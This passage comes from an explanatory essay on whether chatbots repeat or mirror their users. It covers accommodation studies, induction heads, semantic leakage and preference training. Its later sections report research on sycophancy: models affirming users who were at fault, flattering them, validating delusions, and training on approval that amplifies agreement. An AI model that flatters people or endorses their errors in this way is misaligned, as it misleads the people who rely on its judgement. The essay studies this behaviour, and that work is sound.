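With answers of 14 words, the score is 0.12, about the same as for people in the everyday dialogues. With answers of 60 words it rises to 0.43, about the same as for ChatGPT, and with 250 words it reaches 0.87. The writer's tendency to repeat the other person is the same in all three cases, so length alone could produce a gap as large as the one Blevins found, although real writers are more complicated than this.

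The kind of request also affects how many of the user's words appear in the reply. The English list of nouns includes "story", "code", "character" and "product". Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a product description or find a bug in some code will almost inevitably get those words back, as they would from a human copywriter or programmer. Where possible, Blevins kept only nouns that have a synonym, so that the writer would have a choice, but few programmers would call code anything else.

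The technical support chats are a partial check, because the volunteers were also answering requests. The volunteers scored only .103, which suggests that a shared subject isn't enough to produce ChatGPT's score. But they typed short lines, so their low score may again reflect length. A fairer test would be to give people the same requests and ask them for answers as long as ChatGPT's.

Function words depend less on the topic, and the difference for them was smaller. ChatGPT's average score was .068, compared with .035 for its users and between .020 and .036 in the human conversations. ChatGPT therefore probably adapts to its users somewhat more than people adapt to each other. Message length could still explain the difference, since a long message is more likely to contain any given type of word and may also get a longer reply.

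### GPT-4o and other evidence on style

The ChatGPT conversations that Blevins analysed came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, used the same collection to study GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Their sample has 1,319 English conversations with at least five exchanges each.

Their measure handles length better because it compares proportions, so a long reply doesn't automatically score higher. They calculated what proportion of the words in each message belonged to each of ten types of function word, such as articles or negations. They then compared the ten proportions in one message with those in another, on a scale where identical patterns score 1. The proportions are unreliable in very short messages.

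Chen and colleagues made this comparison twice for each GPT-4o reply, once with the user message it answered and once with a random message from a different conversation. The replies were closer in style to their own user's message by .068, a difference that would be about zero if GPT-4o wrote in the same style to everyone. In the reverse comparison, users' messages were closer to the preceding GPT-4o reply than to a random reply, by .037. Both figures are almost the same as Blevins's for function words, but only by coincidence, since the scales are different.

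GPT-4o adapted most at the start. The difference was .171 for its first reply, then settled at around .068 for the next ten. Users changed more slowly, with their use of "I" and "you" moving closer to GPT-4o's over the conversation.

Some of this similarity probably also comes from a shared subject. The random messages could be about anything, so a reply about cooking might be compared with a message about tax. Articles and prepositions contributed most to the difference, and their frequency depends on the type of text. Program code, for example, contains few articles whoever writes it.

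People don't always converge, however. Chen and colleagues also applied their method to 500 telephone conversations between strangers, and found that the speakers resembled their own partner less than they resembled a random person. One possible reason is that people on the telephone take different roles, with one telling a story while the other mostly listens. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of these effects, since one collection is typed and the other spoken.

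Models also adapt to each other. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, instructed pairs of models to begin with different ways of speaking and had them talk to each other. In the GPT-4o conversations, the two speakers repeated each other's sentence structures more than structures from other conversations, and kept adapting throughout.

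*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract from August 2026, covers a much larger collection of 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports that the two sides moved closer in meaning in about 77 per cent of cases, but that their language moved apart in about 57 per cent. So the user and the model can focus more on a shared subject while still writing very differently.

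### Reading level in Anthropic's data

Models match users most closely in how difficult their language is. In Anthropic's schooling estimates, the averages for prompts and replies had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states (including Washington, DC, and excluding Wyoming). A correlation of 1 would mean that the replies' average could be calculated exactly from the prompts' average.

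Anthropic concludes that Claude can write in a sophisticated way but tends to do so only when the prompt is sophisticated. This may be true, but correlations between regional averages are weak evidence for it, as the following invented example shows. Each pair of numbers gives the years of schooling needed to read a prompt and its reply.

| Country | Four conversations (prompt, reply) | Average prompt | Average reply |
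|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 7), (7, 13), (13, 7), (13, 13) | 10 | 10 |
| B | (8, 8), (8, 14), (14, 8), (14, 14) | 11 | 11 |
| C | (9, 9), (9, 15), (15, 9), (15, 15) | 12 | 12 |

Within each country, a simple prompt is equally likely to get a simple or an advanced reply, and so is an advanced prompt. The correlation between prompt and reply is only 0.07 across the twelve conversations, but exactly 1 across the three pairs of country averages. Averaging cancels out the large differences between conversations and leaves only the small differences between countries, and the three pairs of averages happen to fall on a rising straight line.

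In Anthropic's real data, the prompt and reply within a single conversation probably match more closely than this, because the subject affects both. Requests for help with software needed about 13.8 years of schooling to understand, and so did Claude's replies to them. For everyday personal tasks, the figures were between 9.1 and 9.4 years. A country where many people use Claude for programming will therefore have high averages for both prompts and replies, even if Claude never adjusts its language to an individual user. Claude also made both estimates, so if it tends to rate anything about software as advanced, the correlation will rise however the text is written.

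A better test would phrase one question at several reading levels and check whether the reading level of the replies changes to match. But even a perfect match would show little about repetition, because replies at the same reading level can differ in how much they add. The reply that attributed the baker's queue to slow coffee is about as easy to read as the one that only restated the problem. Similarly, a doctor can explain a diagnosis at the patient's reading level and still tell them something new.

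### How often models repeat the question

These measurements don't show whether models simply repeat the user's text, but *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in 477,240 replies from six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Only 176 replies, about one in 2,700, repeated the question almost word for word. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, produced 117 of them, and GPT-5.4 produced none in 28,435 replies.

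The check was a side issue in a study of whether models stop explaining their reasoning when told to. The questions came from standard tests and included yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice exam questions and maths problems. One was what share of its GDP the United States spent on its military in 2017, with four percentages to choose from. Another was to find the area of a rectangle from the length of its diagonal, given that it is twice as long as it is wide.

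Questions like these give a model little opportunity to repeat the user. They have a correct answer that the prompt doesn't identify, and nobody describes a problem at work or asks for a second opinion. Some of the instructions also required the answer without reasoning, so many replies were a single letter or "yes".

The definition of repetition was also strict. Lei and colleagues used a program that flagged text only if neither it nor the question was more than one and a half times as long as the other, and at least 80 per cent of the four-word sequences in each appeared in the other. For example, the program would not flag the reply "You want to know how long it takes to boil an egg" to the question "How long does it take to boil an egg?" The reply adds nothing, but the only four-word sequence the two share is "to boil an egg", which is one of six in the question and one of nine in the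 reply.

The program would also miss a reply that repeated a twenty-word question and then gave an eighty-word solution, because the reply would be five times as long as the question. This is sensible if the aim is to find replies that only restate the question, but the 0.037 per cent therefore leaves out restatements at the start of longer replies.

To catch rewording, Lei and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify any text before the answer. It classified this text as only paraphrase in 477 replies, or 0.100 per cent. The share was highest, at 1 per cent, when the models had to solve maths problems and give only the answer. In this check too, a reply that paraphrased the question and then worked out the answer counted as reasoning. The audit is good evidence that current models rarely return a test question in place of an answer, but it doesn't show how often they restate what a user says when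 describing a difficult week.

### How many of a reply's words could come from the user

In Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o conversations, the median user message was 18 words long and the median reply was 271, which limits how much of a reply can be copied from the message. If the reply contains about 150 different words, which is a rough guess, an 18-word message can supply at most 12 per cent of them. Earlier messages might supply a few more. Many of the shared words would be ones like "the" and "is", which the reply would have contained anyway.

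A reply can contain much more of the user's wording when the user pastes in text. If someone pastes in an essay and asks for corrections, nearly every word of the reply may be theirs, as they would want. User messages in the same conversations averaged 324 words, far above the median, because some users pasted in very long texts.

A reply to a short message can contain every important noun in it and still consist mostly of other words. This helps explain why ChatGPT often reuses its users' nouns, while models almost never repeat a whole question. Models also adapt their style to the user, probably more than people do, but the measured differences are modest, and some of them come from the subject or the length of the reply.

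Most of the words in a typical reply to a short prompt are not the user's, so the complaint is wrong for short prompts if taken literally. But the first reply to the baker would also do well on most of these tests, even though it contained no new information for the baker. It mostly reworded the prompt, keeping only a few key nouns.

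## Why models repeat the user, and when repetition helps

Models reuse their users' words partly because pretraining rewards copying. Ordinary text is repetitive. A contract names the same two parties on every page, and a program keeps referring to the same variables. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60 per cent of the tokens in one popular training collection have already appeared earlier in the same stretch of about 4,000 tokens. Many of these must be words like "the", which a model could often predict without copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, counted a token only if it had already followed the same preceding token, as "York" does when "New York" appears a second time. In their training data, 31.7 per cent of tokens met this stricter test. A model will predict much of this text better if it can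 find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next.

### Attention and induction heads

Most current chat models are transformers, networks made of layers that repeatedly update a list of numbers for each token. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. At the current position, a head computes a score sⱼ for each position j up to that point, which measures how well that position matches a search pattern. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

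wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The head adds a weighted average of the information at those positions to the current one. If one of nine positions has a score of 5 and the other eight have a score of 0, that position gets about 95 per cent of the weight, so nearly all the added information comes from it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated sequence. One of their examples is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". If each word is one token, the steps are:

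1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "sat" now contains the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer searches for positions whose record contains "cat". This second head is the induction head.
3. The position of "sat" matches, so it gets most of the weight.
4. The induction head raises the probability that the next token is "sat".
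5. If the model selects "sat", the same steps then favour "on".

The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones, so a model can repeat a surname that never occurred in its training data. It can also cause wrong predictions. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that their models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after forming induction heads, but worse at predicting "Potter" in that first "Mrs Potter".

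The models with at least two layers formed induction heads abruptly, early in training, and at the same time became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Switching off the heads in small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested the heads' role directly in somewhat larger models. Switching off every induction head left models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters no better than chance at predicting artificial sequences from patterns in the prompt. A model with 3 billion parameters did only slightly better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

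Şahin and colleagues tested whether repetition in the training text causes models to learn copying. They trained one model in the usual way and another whose training ignored every token that it could have predicted by copying an earlier pair. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7 per cent of repeated random sequences, compared with 13.3 per cent for the other model. A third model, whose training ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5 per cent, so training on fewer tokens does not explain the difference.

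The model that was poor at copying could still produce answers that its prompt did not contain. One task, for instance, gives the capitals of Greece and China as examples and asks for the capital of Egypt. Across 34 tasks of this kind, the poor copier scored an average of 19.5 per cent by the end of training, compared with 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples, the poor copier scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. Part of the ordinary model's earlier score apparently came from copying answers from the examples.

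### Copying the meaning

The first reply to the baker reworded the prompt, which copying one token at a time doesn't explain. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found another group of heads that copy the meanings of whole words. When they switched off these heads in Llama-2-7b, the model got worse at translating words and finding synonyms but could still copy text literally. When they switched off the token-copying heads instead, the model could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate and repeat English words.

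A paraphrase of the user's message can also come from copying. With 32 token-copying heads switched off, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy exactly, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and leaving out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b, after the same treatment, rewrote a short piece of Python code in a more compact form.

These experiments show how a model can restate a prompt, but not why it would do so in a chat. Induction heads also explain only part of how a model uses its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models and found that learning a new task from a few examples depended mainly on other heads, which encode what the task is. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones. Even for literal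 copying, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that five known induction heads accounted for only 60.8 per cent of the benefit a model got from it. Most of these experiments used models with no more than about 8 billion parameters, so the details may differ in the leading chat models.

In a long conversation, the prompt also includes the model's earlier replies, and models repeat those too. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary. Across four models, including GPT-5.2, this shortened the median new reply by roughly 25 per cent, usually without lowering its quality as judged by another model. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used one method of data analysis and later told the model to use a different one. When the prompt included the full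 earlier reply, the model kept a setting from the first method, which caused a bug. Some of the repetition that users notice in long chats may therefore come from the model's own text.

### Semantic leakage

A word in the prompt can affect a reply even if the reply neither repeats nor paraphrases it. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave GPT-4o "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model continued with "school bus driver". After "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", it wrote "eucalyptus leaves". They call it semantic leakage when the meaning of an irrelevant word in the prompt unduly influences the output. It also occurs in longer replies. When asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes, and it set a story about a child named Coral by the sea.

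To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts containing an irrelevant word and paired each with a version without it. They checked which of the two answers was closer in meaning to the irrelevant word. Without leakage, each answer should be closer about half the time. In the 13 models they tested, the answer to the prompt with the irrelevant word was closer in 61 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. A score of 75 per cent can occur when only half the answers show leakage, because those contribute 50 points and the other half, splitting evenly, contribute 25.

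One possible explanation is that the model builds a consistent picture of a person from the little it has been told. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts that name two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still showed leakage, and four showed more than when both sentences were about the same person, which counts against this explanation. But a person asked to continue such an odd pair of sentences might also assume that the koalas were relevant. Gonen and colleagues noted that leakage resembles priming in people, where a word affects how they respond to the next one, and left the comparison for later research.

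Leakage can matter more when the association is a stereotype. Chen, West and Gonen wrote prompts in which someone walks past a place such as a cosmetics store, then asked for the person's likely gender. Words associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 per cent to 34.8 per cent, though walking past a shop is almost no evidence of gender.

Leakage is hard to classify under the reflection claim. The prompt doesn't mention a job, so "school bus driver" is added content, but the model chose that job because of the user's word "yellow", and the user learns nothing about the man from it. A reply can therefore depend heavily on the prompt without restating it and still carry no information about the question.

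The Llama models with chat training leaked more than those with only pretraining. For Llama 3 8B, one measure of leakage rose from 69.6 to 78.1 per cent. Gonen and colleagues suggest that chat training may reward answers with leakage because they seem more specific, but did not test the idea.

### What preference training may add

The available evidence gives little support to the idea that preference training also encourages restatement. It could do so if the people who rate replies like those that begin by repeating the problem, since this shows that the model has taken in the request. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people in several kinds of dialogue, counting the moves that speakers use to establish a shared understanding, such as asking what someone means or saying "I understand". The models made fewer of these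 moves than people did, and training on preference data reduced the number further. However, a brief "I understand" is not a restatement, so raters might still favour a longer summary of the request.

During training, a reward model often stands in for the raters by predicting which replies they would prefer. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), one such model gave "Rome" a higher final score than "It is Rome" as an answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" Its running score dropped at "It is" and rose sharply at "Rome". This is one question with a very short answer, and a preamble might do better when a user describes a painful divorce.

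There is more evidence on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that longer replies are over-represented among those people prefer, and that training can greatly amplify a slight preference for length. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The replies it chose were only 7.5 per cent longer on average than those it rejected, and it chose the longest in 30.8 per cent of cases, against 20 per cent by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a longer correct one.

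A preference for longer replies could encourage restatement, because repeating the user easily adds length without risking a factual error. But extra facts, examples or warnings also add length, and these studies don't show how much of the length is restatement. Preference training can also reward agreement with the user, which may lead models to repeat the user's opinions more.

Automatic measures of quality could also encourage models to repeat the user. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in replies, measures relevance by how similar a reply is to its prompt, so a reply that only restated the prompt would score as highly relevant.

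### Repeating the question to get a better answer

A restatement that tells the user nothing new can still help if it improves the rest of the reply, because the model predicts the next words partly from what it has just written.

*EchoPrompt* (Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, 2023) tested whether repetition helps by instructing models to repeat or rephrase a question before answering it. In one example, the model had to work out how much money Kelly has left if she starts with five quarters and two dimes and buys a can of pop for 55 cents. When told only to think step by step, as is usual, the model added up the coins and answered 145 cents, leaving out the purchase. When also told to repeat the question, it wrote out the whole problem, subtracted the 55 cents and correctly answered 90.

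Having GPT-3.5-Turbo restate each question before answering raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76.1 to 82.6 per cent. The method did not significantly improve results on multiple-choice or commonsense questions, and it did not help with tasks a model could not do at all. Mekala and colleagues could not explain why it worked.

Users can also repeat the question. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, put the same question into a prompt one, three or five times. They tested five models on 500 questions from each of three collections, with and without a passage that contained the answer. The largest gain was 6 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 without the passage, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Paraphrasing the question didn't help either. With 500 questions per collection, the experiment could easily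 have missed a gain of one or two points.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports much better results when the entire prompt is repeated. The paper's explanation is that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a multiple-choice prompt lists the options before the question, the model processes the options without access to the question. When the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy.

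They ran 70 tests with seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and told the models not to reason before answering. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 tests and never significantly reduced it. Their threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant results, some of them losses. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as the explanation predicts. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length alone didn't cause the gains.

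The largest gain came from a task that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the effect. They gave the model a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21 to 97 per cent. Few users need to find a name by its position in a list, but the same difficulty could arise when someone pastes in a long document and puts the question at the end.

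The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Shaier and colleagues repeated only the question, while Leviathan and colleagues repeated the whole prompt. But Shaier and colleagues also put the question both before and after the passage, so that the model could process the passage with the question already available, and still found no significant gain. The benefit may therefore depend on the task, and be larger for lists and multiple-choice options than for ordinary reading passages. It can also depend on the model. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024), models had to decide whether the writer of a social media post was depressed. Repeating the instruction to answer only yes or no raised accuracy by more than 10 per cent for some Mistral-based models and by 1 or 2 per cent for most others, but lowered it for Claude 3 Sonnet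 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

When Leviathan and colleagues encouraged the models to think step by step, the advantage of repetition nearly disappeared. Repetition helped in 5 tests, hurt in 1 and made no clear difference in 22. They point out that such reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the request. Many current chat models reason before they reply, and the user may see little of that text. These models can therefore get any benefit of repetition without restating anything in the reply.

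Better copying can also help later in a solution, when a model must carry numbers and names from one line to the next. Godey and Artzi added a copying component to a model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained versions with and without it in the same way. The version with the component scored 33.1 per cent on GSM8K, and the other scored 28.9 per cent. None of these experiments tested a conversational opening such as "It sounds as though long Saturday queues are costing you customers", so they don't show that such restatement improves the advice that follows.

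### What a restatement does for the user

A restatement can reveal a misunderstanding. Suppose the baker asks how to get rid of "the Saturday line", meaning the queue, and the chatbot begins, "You want to stop selling the products you offer only on Saturdays." This sentence contains no information about the queue, but it lets the baker see that the model has taken "line" to mean a range of products, and correct it before reading further. An exact copy of the baker's words would have hidden the mistake, so a paraphrase is more useful here. Neither is much use for a request that leaves little room for misunderstanding, such as 17 × 23.

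Restatement can also put scattered notes in order. A tenant might dictate twenty remarks about a dispute with a landlord and get back a list of events in date order, which shows that the landlord first complained a week after the tenant reported a leak. Both dates were in the prompt, but the tenant may not have noticed the sequence. In that case the list adds content, as the conclusion of an argument can.

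Finally, a restatement may prompt the user to think. In a practice called rubber ducking, programmers explain a problem aloud to a silent listener, sometimes an actual rubber duck, and often find the solution as they talk. Appleton (2023), in *Epistemic Rubber Ducking with Large Language Models*, proposed using language models in a similar way, to examine one's own beliefs and the evidence for them. Appleton argued for this use partly because GPT-3 was an unreliable source of facts. For example, it named Theresa May as prime minister years after she had left office. In a 2026 note, Appleton acknowledged that models had improved enormously since then but stood by the core argument. But Appleton's ideal partner does more than restate what the user said, since it also asks questions and points out gaps.

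Users could arguably do much of this alone. A rubber duck never replies, so any benefit of talking to one must come from explaining the problem, and someone who has typed out a clear prompt has already done that. *Prompting Myself* (2025), a post by CstineSublime on the forum LessWrong, gives one example. The writer asked chatbots for career advice and got vague replies. After many attempts, the writer concluded that working out what the problem was mattered more than the wording of the prompt, and that they could probably have learned this without a language model.

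Some people might never write their problem down without a chatbot to send it to. The chatbot then helps by giving them somewhere to send the message, and any reply might do as well. An experiment could test whether the restatement itself helps by having everyone write out a problem and giving only half of them a restatement. Users can also sort their own notes, although a model will often do it faster. But they need to see their request in the model's words to find out how the model has interpreted it.

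## When the model reflects the user's opinions

A reply can add a lot that the user didn't type and still be useless as a second opinion. One reply to the baker endorsed the second till and supported it with figures from the theory of waiting lines. The figures were added content, but the baker also wanted to know whether the plan was good. The endorsement is evidence of that only if the model would have been less likely to endorse a bad plan. A sycophantic model might have produced equally new arguments for any plan the baker proposed.

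### What a reviewer's praise is worth

Suppose half of all business plans are good, and a reviewer praises 90 per cent of the good ones and 75 per cent of the bad ones. Given 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, this reviewer praises 165, of which 90 are good. A user whose plan gets praise should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is good from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent.

A more selective reviewer also praises 90 per cent of good plans, but only 20 per cent of bad ones. Given 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, this reviewer praises 110, of which 90 are good. Praise therefore raises the chance that a plan is good from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent.

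Mutual information combines the effects of praise and criticism in one number. If Z is the quality of the plan and Y is the verdict, then

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

This is the earlier formula with the two variables swapped, which gives the same result. It comes to 0.669 − 0.640, or about 0.03 bits, for the lenient reviewer and 0.993 − 0.595, or about 0.40 bits, for the discriminating reviewer. The table adds two more reviewers.

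| Reviewer | Good plans praised | Bad plans praised | Chance the plan is good after praise | Chance the plan is good after criticism | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 75% | 55% | 29% | 0.03 bits |
| Discriminating | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% | 0.40 bits |
| Harsh | 25% | 10% | 71% | 45% | 0.03 bits |
| Praises everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | (never criticises) | 0 bits |

The lenient reviewer's rare criticisms are worth taking seriously because they lower the chance that the plan is good to 29 per cent. The harsh reviewer is no more informative than the lenient one. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point about users who tell a chatbot to be "brutally honest". They may get criticism of everything, when they need a critic whose verdict depends on the quality of the idea.

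These figures don't depend on how the reviewer writes. The lenient reviewer could write a thousand original words about each plan, and the verdict would still carry only 0.03 bits about the plan's quality. But the reasons may be more useful than the verdict, because the user can check them. If the formula for waiting lines is right, the baker can use it even if the model would have praised any plan.

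In the worst case, the model adopts the user's opinion from the prompt. Its verdict then depends on the plan only through that opinion, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more information about the plan than the opinion does.

### How training on approval can reward agreement

A model can learn to flatter users even if its developers don't want it to. People comparing sample replies may slightly prefer the one that agrees with them, and a reward model trained on their choices will then score agreement a little higher.

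A small preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. In a common form of preference training, the developer rewards the model for replies that raters would prefer and penalises it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty and training reaches its mathematical optimum, the odds that the model agrees are multiplied by

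(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to agree half the time would agree about 98 per cent of the time. Real training doesn't reach the optimum, and raters who notice a false statement will usually mark it down. The example therefore shows only how a mild preference could become a strong tendency.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* cites early work showing that models often abandoned correct answers to factual questions when users pushed back with something like "Are you sure?" Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), cites a 2023 Anthropic study as evidence that rewarding models for answers people like encourages this behaviour.

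In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained of excessive flattery. The update had also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users seem to like agreement even when they get more from being challenged. Lee describes an experiment by Braeden Hall and William Hart, published online in October 2026, in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer answers and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much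 the same effects as the validating one.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real use. It looked for conversations that might weaken users' judgement, for example because the model validated a persecution story or wrote a personal message that the user apparently sent word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. Training a model on those ratings without correcting for this could make the problem worse.

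### Advice and politics after two weeks of conversation

Most tests of sycophancy give the model a single message and no history with the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested what happens when the model can draw on two weeks of conversation with the user. The participants were 38 students at 11 American colleges, with political views from very liberal to very conservative. They asked GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, sending an average of 90 queries each.

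The researchers then measured two kinds of sycophancy. To measure agreement, they took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in all ten. The researchers rewrote each story so that any student might have sent it, ended it with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and gave it to five models. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its judgements matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5 per cent of a sample.

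Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile. The profile summarised what the conversations revealed about the student and came with an instruction to personalise the reply.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with the conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
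| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |

The memory profile had by far the largest effect on three of the models, but the instruction to personalise may explain part of that effect. Neither kind of background made GPT 5.1, the newest model in the test, significantly more agreeable.

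Some of the increase did not depend on the individual student. When the researchers replaced the real history with random conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophantic replies still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, the rise was about as large as with the real history. So these models became more lenient in long conversations even when the text contained none of the user's opinions.

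The other kind, perspective sycophancy, is closer to what people mean when they call a model a mirror. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained one policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration, taxes and abortion. For each topic, the student read two explanations in random order, one written with their conversation history and one without it. The student then rated how closely each explanation matched their political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

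Access to the history made no significant difference by itself. The average rating changed by +0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini, and both changes could easily be due to chance. The models also guessed each student's politics from the conversations, and the student rated the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with declined guesses scored as 0. But each extra point of accuracy went with a rise in the match of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate one therefore went with a rise of about 0.40 for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini, which the paper rounds to between a quarter and half a point.

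The shift is modest on a four-point scale and comes from a small group of students. But the prompt asked for a policy without mentioning the student's politics, so a reader who compared the prompt with the reply would find nothing repeated. The student might learn about a policy that was new to them without realising the model had chosen it to suit them.

### How often models take the user's side

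In March 2026 Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and others at Stanford published a larger study of personal advice in the journal *Science*. They tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on situations that people had asked for advice about. One person had left litter hanging on a branch in a park without bins. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT blamed the park and called it "commendable" that the person had looked for a bin. One person wrote in a popular answer that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their litter home.

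Fortune reported that the chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more than people did. Lee (2026) argues in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?") that this means percentage points. People affirmed the user 39 per cent of the time, and the most agreeable model, one of Meta's Llama models, did so 94 per cent of the time. A Korean newspaper gave the difference between these two rates as 55 points, which is 94 minus 39. If the average difference of 49 is also in points, the models affirmed users about 88 per cent of the time. If it is relative to the human rate, they did so about 58 per cent of the time.

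The models disagreed with users more when the user had clearly done something wrong, but not reliably. In about 2,000 Reddit stories where most commenters blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. To turn this into information, we also need to know how often they side with writers whom Reddit cleared. Suppose that figure is 90 per cent, and that half of all writers are in the right. A writer who gets the model's support should then raise the chance that they were right from 50 to 64 per cent, and the verdict carries about 0.14 bits. That is more than the lenient reviewer provides, but only about a third as much as the discriminating one. (The calculation treats the Reddit majority as correct, which it won't always be.)

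The Stanford team also ran experiments with 2,405 people. Lee reports that after a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up with the other person. They also trusted that AI more. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 per cent. So a reply could change what people believed and did even if it contained almost no information about who was right.

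Other tests suggest that developers can reduce the problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit, compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less. Results differed greatly between the chat interface and the programming interface (API), which is a problem for other research because most automated tests use the API.

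404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged an invented user with signs of psychosis, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model pushed back. Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which telling the model not to simply agree reduced replies that endorsed a delusion by 73.8 per cent. But the user in that simulation was always wrong, so a model that disagreed with everyone would also have done well. A test would also have to include users who are right to show that a model has become better at judging when to disagree.

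### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

The longest well-documented case of a chatbot agreeing with its user is also one of the best arguments against the idea that chatbots only mirror their users. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet.

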